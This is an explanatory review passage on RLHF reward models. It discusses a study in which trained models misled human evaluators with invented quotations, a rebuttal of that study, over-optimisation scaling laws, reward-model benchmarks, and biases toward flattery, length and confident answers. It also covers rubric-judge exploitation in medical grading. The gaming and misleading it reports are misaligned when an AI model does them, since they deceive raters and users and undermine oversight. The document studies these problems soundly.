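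Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", with U for unintended, because nobody had told the models to deceive. "Mislead" here describes the effect on the evaluators, and it applies even if nothing inside the model marked its answer as wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained programming model. Perhaps that model contained no clear internal sign that its program was wrong, though the experiment doesn't settle this.

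### What the models could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR blog, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the code. They had reproduced the reading result with the general reward model, apart from the human study, and found that in each run the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The released model from before RLHF already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

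A likely reason is that the code cut off each story, so the model in training saw at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, it found the shortened one insufficient to determine the correct answer for about 86–88% of questions. A model that guessed on those questions and got all the others right would score only 56% or 57%, so the model in training had almost no room to improve by being correct.

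During training, the reward models scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without the story. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check its quotations. This largely explains the invented evidence, because the model had to defend an answer about a story it had mostly not read, and the reward model couldn't penalise it for making things up.

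The faults in the programming task were milder. The code truncated the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged dense code, which would be harder for people to read, but they didn't test this.

### What changed when the story was restored

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. Llama 2 can't handle such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer. Unlike before, reward and accuracy both rose during training. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%.

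Some of that gain may come from learning to finish an answer. A training curve in the post's appendix starts at 36%, well below what guessing would give, and Chandna and colleagues mention that some early replies ran out of space before naming a choice. But 72% is far above what the shortened stories would have allowed, so access to the text mattered.

Chandna and colleagues then kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it again for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so they say that reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting its flaws) was already absent. That definition is narrower than the original finding by Wen and colleagues, who reported that approval rose while correctness stayed flat. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance could still be learning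 to persuade, and human evaluators would be needed to tell whether it is.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the task-specific reading setting or the programming task. A single run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, which strained an academic budget. They argue that a model would have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people, so a reward that tracks correctness removes the main cause of the problem.

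This is a good reason to expect less harm overall, but it doesn't show whether the false positive rate rose. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of its answers wrong, and training could have made those errors more convincing. Suppose the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original general setting. Before training, 51% of answers would be wrong and people would approve 46.7% of those, so 24% of all answers would be wrong but approved. After training, people would approve 70.2% of the 28% that were wrong, or 20% of all answers. People would hold fewer false beliefs, even though the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot.

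### Whether the limits were faults or part of the design

The original researchers disputed that these were bugs. According to Chandna and colleagues, they replied that flaws in the reward models were intrinsic to the design, because limited information and truncation are realistic in human evaluation. Raters with a few minutes can't read a long article for every answer, and judges in the earlier persuasion study hadn't seen the whole story either. They also pointed out that common training software truncates long inputs, and that they had never prompted or directly rewarded a model to deceive people.

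Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other help, including a tool that marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. They add that the paper doesn't mention these limits. This claim is slightly too strong for the reward model, since an appendix lists the model's inputs and the story isn't among them. But a reader could easily miss this, and the main text presents the training as a standard pipeline.

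The reply justifies withholding evidence from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the model in training. Simulating a rushed rater is a reason to withhold part of the evidence from the reward model, although withholding all of it gives the reward model less than a rater would get in three minutes with the passage. Simulating a rushed rater doesn't require withholding evidence from the model being judged. People usually worry about misleading answers because the model may have more information than its raters. In the reading experiment it usually had less, since the evaluators had the whole passage and the model had been trained on a fragment.

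The appendix experiment does give the original paper some support. If it used the same shortened stories, as seems likely, then truncation alone didn't make the outputs so misleading, and much of the effect came from rewarding plausible arguments. Neither side appears to have published anything further on the dispute, and no independent group seems to have repeated the human study with the faults fixed.

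### The same pattern in other experiments

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct and supplied the reward. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, training did not use the reference answers, but the judge could see the full text of the problem and the solution.

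During training, accuracy on new problems first rose from roughly 66%, about the judge's own level, to a peak near 73%. It then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable indicators of which solutions were right. This over-optimisation happened even though no text was missing. But the judge was a fixed AI model whose errors the training could exploit thousands of times, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the same solutions would have misled people.

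Kenton and colleagues got better results by adding a critic, which earned reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed high for much longer. But without a word limit, the critic won almost every case because the judge favoured long critiques.

Earlier studies of persuasion also suggest that judges do better when a persuader has an opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, selecting a single model's most persuasive arguments made AI judges less accurate, but the same kind of selection made them more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained the models instead of selecting among their arguments. It also found that judges did better as debaters learned to win, but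 it found no such relationship for single persuaders. Both studies told the models to persuade, so the results show how judges respond to one-sided arguments, but not that ordinary RLHF leads models to produce such arguments without being told to.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied replies closer to those of everyday assistants. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the top rating of 5, well above the share before training. On the Marketplace benchmark, the replies also contained more empty rhetoric, vague hedging, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. Ratings and misleading language both rose, but that doesn't prove the misleading language caused the higher ratings. Training could have made the replies more useful in some ways while also making them less honest.

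### Hired raters and users

Chandna and colleagues consider it clear in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products, but they attribute those cases to user feedback. Their doubt is about standard RLHF with hired raters, which they call importantly different without going into the reasons.

One likely reason is that hired raters have less at stake. Someone paid to judge a business plan loses nothing if the reply calls it weak, while the person who wrote the plan may want to hear that it's good. The developer can also train raters, give them time to check claims, mix in questions with known answers and dismiss people who do badly, as Wen and colleagues did. None of this is practical with millions of users pressing thumbs-up. Users also reveal their hopes and worries during a conversation, so a model trained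 on their approval could learn to tell each of them what they want to hear (see "The GPT-4o update of April 2025").

Users have advantages over raters, since they know what they meant by the request and may find out later whether the advice worked. The raters' main advantage is that someone can check their work, but that helps little if nobody does or if the question has no answer to check against.

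The experiments also do not separate users from hired raters as neatly as the dispute suggests. The general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where people judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves. These voters are closer to users than to hired raters, although they visit the site to compare models and may have little stake in the answer. Chandna and colleagues reran only the setting that used this reward model. Their encouraging result therefore comes from a reward based on something like user feedback, on a task where the reward model could look up the facts.

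### What carries over to advice

After the re-examination, the reading figures are a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters, because the model in that setup could hardly improve by answering correctly. The programming figures are more reliable, since about two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward resembled what evaluators did, but they come from one small model and ten students.

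The faults matter less for advice. Withholding the story was unrealistic for reading comprehension, because a developer could have supplied it. When someone asks whether to leave their job, the equivalent of the story is their circumstances and their future, and the assistant and the reward model both have perhaps a paragraph about these. Chandna and colleagues expect models to be truthful when truthfulness is highly rewarded, and their rerun supports that. For much advice, this reward is mostly missing because neither the rater nor the reward model can tell which reply is right.

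The comparison is also limited because the reading model had to choose A or B and defend its choice, while an assistant can ask about the person's savings or say that it doesn't know. Neither experiment gave the model those options. Whether training encourages an assistant to do either depends on how raters score a question or an admission of doubt against a confident answer.

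## Errors in reward models and the tests for them

In most RLHF training, a reward model determines whether an admission of doubt scores higher or lower than a confident answer, and no person reads either reply. Its scores reflect the raters' mistakes as well as errors of its own. Developers would like to find these errors before training starts, because a training run is expensive and the reward model's score can rise during it even if the replies don't improve.

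### Quality rises, then falls

Measuring the damage from reward model errors requires true scores for many thousands of replies, which would cost too much to collect from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised an assistant against one of them, and recorded the assistant's scores from both that model and the gold model.

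They plotted both scores against the KL distance between the changed assistant and the original. For each reply the changed assistant writes, the probability that it gives that reply is divided by the probability that the original would. The KL distance is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the changed assistant's replies. For example, if an assistant has only two possible replies to a prompt and originally gives the flattering one 10% of the time, the distance is 0.51 if training raises this to 50%, and 2.30 if the assistant always flatters.

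Best-of-n also moves the assistant away from its starting point, since the chosen reply tends to come from the top 1/n or so of what it would write. The distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues write d for its square root and found that the gold score followed

gold = d(a − b·d)

where gold is the gain over the starting assistant, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back. Here is an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

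| Samples per prompt | KL distance | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, or about 148 samples, and has lost a quarter of its gain by 22,000 samples. The learned score would keep rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt. When they tested it with up to 60,000, it predicted the gold scores well.

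For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(a − b·ln d), which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same distance can correspond to different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever their size.

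Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies that lie outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always have been better in that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall. If a learned score equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always means higher quality on average. When the noise varies as much as quality does, each extra point of score brings an average of half a point of quality.

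Later work supports the formula's general shape. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and added the amount of preference data to the formula. The extended formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model.

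A gold model is still a reward model, though, so its labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because their experiment measures only how far the learned score departs from those labels. If the gold model overrates flattery, its scores could keep rising while users get worse advice. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem in their mathematics experiment by using reference answers instead of a gold model. Accuracy there also rose and then fell.

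### A benchmark of right and wrong replies

Developers rarely have a gold model, so they test a reward model on a fixed set of replies and hope the result predicts how training will go. The first widely used benchmark for this, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one good reply and one bad one. The reward model passes an item if it scores the good reply higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse RLHF results.

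*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished messages that people had sent to chatbots, so developers can't have trained on them. Most items pair one good reply with three bad ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. The last column below gives the results of the top scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 84.1.

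| Domain | Prompts | How the benchmark separates good from bad | Top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges agree on whether the reply is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority answer, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and human checks on when to comply | 96.7 |
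| Focus | 495 | Bad replies answer a slightly altered request | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Several right answers, checked by hand | 81.2 |

The "Ties" items are prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap in score between right and wrong answers has to exceed the gaps among the right answers. If "red" scored far above "green", training would teach the assistant to say "red" every time.

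Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new version than on the old. The change in format could account for much of the drop, because a model that wins 90% of single comparisons would beat three bad replies only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

For advice, the choice of domains matters more. Malik and colleagues avoided items that depend on people's preferences because those are subjective. No domain tests whether a reply suits the person, so a reply about leaving a job could pass by being accurate and on topic.

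### What the benchmark predicts

Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 replies per prompt, on seven sets of tasks that mostly have checkable answers. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies they chose. In the invented case above, quality is still rising at 16 samples. If real reward models behave similarly, the high correlation is weak evidence of which ones would remain reliable under heavier optimisation.

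The results for PPO were much less clear. An assistant that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training reached about 60 with most reward models, whether they had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. It did much worse with some of the top-scoring reward models, which either came from a different model lineage than the assistant or were trained on different prompts from the ones PPO used. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the leading model. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so damage to the assistant late in training would not have stood out.

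*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a correct ranking may be enough for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks replies perfectly always picks the best one available. PPO and similar methods also use the gaps between scores. They make a reply more probable if it scores above the assistant's average for that prompt, and less probable if it scores below. If three likely replies score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, training barely pushes the assistant towards the third, even if it is much better.

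Some reward models use most of their scale to separate replies the assistant would hardly ever write, so the replies it does write get similar scores. Razin and colleagues measure this problem by reward variance, the spread of scores over the replies the assistant does write. They prove a minimum training time for reaching a given improvement, and this minimum doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its original value. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't solve the problem, because developers usually put the scores on a common scale before training.

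They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter assistant and a gold model. One reward model was the gold model with the gaps between its scores compressed, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the assistant more slowly than reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of the assistant's own replies correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Across all six reward models, improvement after one pass through the data correlated with variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the assistant's replies at −0.28. A measure that combined variance and accuracy correlated with improvement at 0.94.

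The negative correlation is not a good argument for inaccurate reward models, because it comes from six cases, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, and it describes the early part of training. With longer training, gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner, and these models sometimes started to do harm. High variance can make an assistant learn faster, but it can learn the wrong things if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment, a public reward model called RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every assistant, and training with it raised its own score the most, but quality didn't rise to match.

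Two 2026 papers tried to predict training results better than plain accuracy does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking mistake by how much harm it would do in training. The weighted score usually predicted results better than accuracy, but sometimes still poorly. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, verdict accuracy correlated with RLHF results at 0.37, while a score that also checked the reasons reached 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate with the results, but the score that checked reasons still distinguished reward models with nearly identical accuracy.

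Two benchmarks come closer to personal conversation. *PRMB* (2026) uses long dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Its ranking of reward models correlated with their best-of-n results at 0.70, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that only nine reward models were ranked, so swapping two neighbours in one ranking could produce a difference of that size. The best-of-n results also measure how closely the chosen reply resembled a reference counsellor's wording, not whether it would have helped a client. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the better reply depends on the user, the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

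### Changing one feature at a time

Developers can't tell from a reward model's total benchmark score which of its errors training will exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. An assistant trained with the smallest tended to raise its reward by writing longer replies, while one trained with the largest kept its replies at a much steadier length. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't always produce better assistants.

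Testing whether a reward model rewards length itself requires changing a reply's length and nothing else, because ordinary long replies often contain more information than short ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such edits for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each reply to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore gone through the same process, so traces of rewriting couldn't distinguish them. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the result.

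Four reward models and three AI judges then scored the same pairs. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models conflicted with it most often on jargon and vagueness (over 50% of cases) and least often on list formatting (around 15%). Models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people also preferred lists.

These errors come partly from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the four reward models' training data, when only one reply had lists, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn a strong preference from a weak tendency like this. Across the edited pairs, the five features correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices.

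People and reward models each chose the flattering version in roughly half of the sycophancy pairs. But the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of these pairs, so they often rewarded flattery on different pairs than people did. The AI judges chose flattery in about 75% to 85% of pairs (see "AI judges and written grading criteria"). Because the test treats the human majority's choice as correct, a reward model with no measured error would still reward flattery about half the time. The test only measures departures from people's choices, so it can't show where those choices go against people's own interests.

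In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader, on edited replies to questions with known answers. On school maths problems, an older model favoured long answers, as expected. Several newer ones had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

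Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the plain one above the hedged one. Training an assistant on these scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it was right. The questions were more like quiz questions than requests for advice, but there is little reason to expect these models to score hedged answers more favorably when the answer is harder to check.

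In another test, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model got right without it. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate was 31% for the RewardBench 2 leader. The lowest rate, 24%, came from a related model that scored about six points lower on that benchmark, so the leaderboard order did not predict this fault.

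### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the reply with the unwanted feature was always the worse one. The retrained models disagreed with human judgements less often on vagueness (down 22.8 percentage points), jargon (down 17.1) and length (down 3.4). They disagreed more often on lists (up from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (up from 40.6% to 44.4%), because the original models hadn't overrated those features and the retrained ones underrated them. RewardBench scores barely changed, so neither the improvement nor the damage would have been visible from that benchmark.

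Fein and colleagues corrected some errors in their reward model without retraining it. A reward model converts each reply into a long list of numbers, then into a score. The researchers averaged the lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction in which the model represents hedging. Removing that component from the lists reduced the penalty for hedging, and the same method reduced the length bias. The method did not fix the bias toward agreeing with the user. Any correction that made the model favor agreement less when users were wrong also made it favor agreement less when they were right, or had some other drawback.

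Correcting one bias in training can also make the assistant worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant with the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2 and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in a reply. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the assistant's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty neither raised confidence nor lowered accuracy. Hedging takes up words, so the penalty favors dropping it, and a reward model that already gives hedged replies lower scores does nothing to counter this. The shorter replies may also have left less room to recall the answer, so overconfidence may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

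In advice, length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and been judged at fault by other users. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty would therefore slightly favor these replies, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

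A benchmark with fixed replies can't reliably detect this kind of shift, because it contains none of the replies the assistant will learn to write once the reward has changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that differ only in the starting assistant. All four give identical results on the fixed replies, even for someone who knows the replies' true quality, but after training the correction has worked in one case and lowered true quality in another. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none with the evidence needed to rule out a shift. They recommend optimising at least two different assistants against the corrected reward, by best-of-n or a short training run, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in their replies. This test would probably have exposed the trivia problem, but it is no longer a test done before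 training.

### Ensembles, drift penalties and new data

Developers can also try to limit the damage from errors they haven't found. One method is to average the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, so that a bad reply scores well only if most of the models overrate it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that this reduced over-optimisation, especially when the models had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. Some over-optimisation remained because all the models made some of the same errors.

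*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that gains on a proxy carry over to the gold reward when the two are close enough, and uses it to explain why averaging helps. How close an ensemble can get depends on what its members share. If each member's errors have variance s² and any two members' errors correlate at c, the error of the average over k members has variance

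s²(c + (1 − c)/k)

With c = 0.5, five members cut the variance to 0.6s², and adding more cannot cut it below 0.5s². Members trained on the same ratings will share the raters' errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried several AI evaluators on school maths problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training accuracy still fell while the reward kept rising.

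In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty on drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping early. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. A developer without a gold score doesn't know where to stop, and the penalty is the same for good drift as for bad. In the two-reply example, moving from 10% flattery to 50% incurs a penalty of 0.51, and so would the same move toward a reply that was actually better. Lamparth and colleagues used a KL penalty throughout their experiment, and the assistant still became less accurate.

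Fresh preference data deals more directly with replies the reward model has never seen. The developer trains for a while, collects comparisons of the assistant's new replies, fits a new reward model and continues. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k such rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final gold score. With b = 0.25 and d = 4, two rounds add 0.69 and four add 1.39, but gaining another 0.69 takes eight rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns. New comparisons can correct a reward model that has misjudged what raters like, but they can't remove the raters' own bias towards flattery, which will be the same in every round.

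## AI judges and written grading criteria

A developer can write a rubric listing what a good reply should contain and have each item checked, usually by an AI judge, instead of asking which reply is better overall. AI judges have strong biases when they choose without set criteria, and in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues they favoured flattery far more often than people did. A rubric limits the judge to specific questions, such as whether the reply mentions a drug interaction, so flattery should affect the result less.

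Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where physicians can write the criteria and also check the judge's verdicts.

### How points add up in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests assistants on 5,000 health conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for it. Each conversation has its own rubric, and each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, positive if it describes something the reply should do and negative if it describes a fault. An AI grader, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets, and the points for those criteria determine the score.

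In an invented conversation, someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin has had a headache for three days and asks whether they can keep taking ibuprofen. Reply A, in three sentences, tells them to stop because the combination can cause bleeding, suggests asking a pharmacist for an alternative, and asks whether the headache began after a fall. Reply B covers every item in the rubric in 500 words, but adds that aspirin would be a safe substitute. Reply C says that a few more days of ibuprofen will do no harm unless the person becomes confused or weak.

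| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +10 | met | met | – |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +6 | – | met | met |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller | +4 | met | met | – |
| Says it is fine to keep taking ibuprofen | −10 | – | – | met |
| Total points | | 14 | 20 | −4 |
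| Reward | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The last row uses the formula from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which gives credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones:

reward = (positive points earned + negative points avoided) / (all points, ignoring signs)

For reply A, this is (14 + 10)/30 = 0.80. A blank reply would get 10/30 = 0.33 for avoiding the fault, but that does no harm in training, where only the differences between scores matter.

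Reply B gets full marks, but its advice is dangerous because aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin. Reply A gets no marks for asking about a fall, though that question may be the most useful sentence in any of the three replies, because a head injury can cause bleeding inside the skull. One more criterion would fix either problem, but only if the physician had thought of it beforehand.

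### Physicians, graders and missing facts

To validate the grader, OpenAI had physicians apply 34 of the more general criteria to model replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts. Two physicians judged nearly every case (one criterion applied to one reply), and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa a little under 0.4.

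OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the physicians using a measure called macro-F1. For one verdict, such as "met", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × (cases where both say "met") / (times the first says "met" + times the second says "met")

Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met", so a grader can't score well just by giving the more common verdict. A grader that marked everything as met would get 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", or about 0.44 overall. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Two physicians who disagree as often as these did would score about 0.68 against each other. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as often as another physician does, but macro-F1 doesn't measure whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

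Borgohain and Mariathas studied why the physicians disagreed. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest varied from case to case. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the conversation was clear but the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%. Missing facts about the person thus seem to matter more than uncertain medical evidence, although this difference explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the unexplained variation in verdicts could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

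In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Agreement between two groups of physicians averaged 0.772 macro-F1, and a GPT-5.1 judge's agreement with the two groups averaged 0.759. But the judge marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A much smaller judge trained on physicians' verdicts reached 0.826, higher than the agreement between the physician groups, because it had learned the physicians' typical verdict.

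### From criteria to rewards

HealthBench was built to evaluate finished assistants. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used similar rubrics to train an assistant. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, they had a language model read a reference answer and write a rubric. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and the model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

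They then tried two ways of turning the list into a reward. In the explicit version, a judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights, with 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge received the whole list and gave the reply a single rating from 1 to 10. The assistant, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 replies to each question during training.

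The implicit version did best overall. Compared with an assistant trained on a judge's 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 would be a 31% gain. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations from it.

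| What the assistant learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. So part of the 31% gain probably came from information in the reference answers, which the judge didn't see when giving plain ratings, rather than from the checklist format.

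In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench replies. An assistant that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would keep that advantage in the test. The baseline trained on the same judge's overall ratings could also have learned to exploit them, but only the rubric-trained assistants had practised satisfying lists of criteria, which is what HealthBench tests. GPQA avoids this problem because its questions have an answer key, but the gain there was much smaller, and choosing the right option isn't the same as giving good advice. Gunjal and colleagues list dialogue among the areas where the method still needs testing.

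### What happened under a different judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, addressed this by separating the training judge from the evaluators. They again trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant on medical and science questions. Either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the reward. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the replies.

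Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three evaluators rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The scores it gave kept climbing while the evaluators' scores levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

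The training judges made similar mistakes whatever their strength. For instance, some accepted half of a two-part requirement or took a claim as stated when the reply only hinted at it. Others gave credit to replies that mentioned the right topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini did this about seven times as often.

On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score of the assistant trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from about 0.23 to 0.29, then fell to 0.28. The decline is the over-optimisation seen with learned reward models, but most of the gain survived. This suggests that the improvement in *Rubrics as Rewards* wasn't purely an artefact of using the same judge for training and evaluation, though the size of that improvement remains doubtful.

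Testing the judges on fixed replies would have given little warning that the gap between them would become much larger during training. On ordinary medical replies that experts had already graded, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.763 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.802, about the same as the three evaluators.

Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a way to detect the problem without outside judges. They had the assistant write replies with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those replies with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training teaches the assistant to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the evaluators' scores peaked. This could help a developer decide when to stop training, but only if the rubric describes a good reply.

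### Higher rubric scores for worse replies

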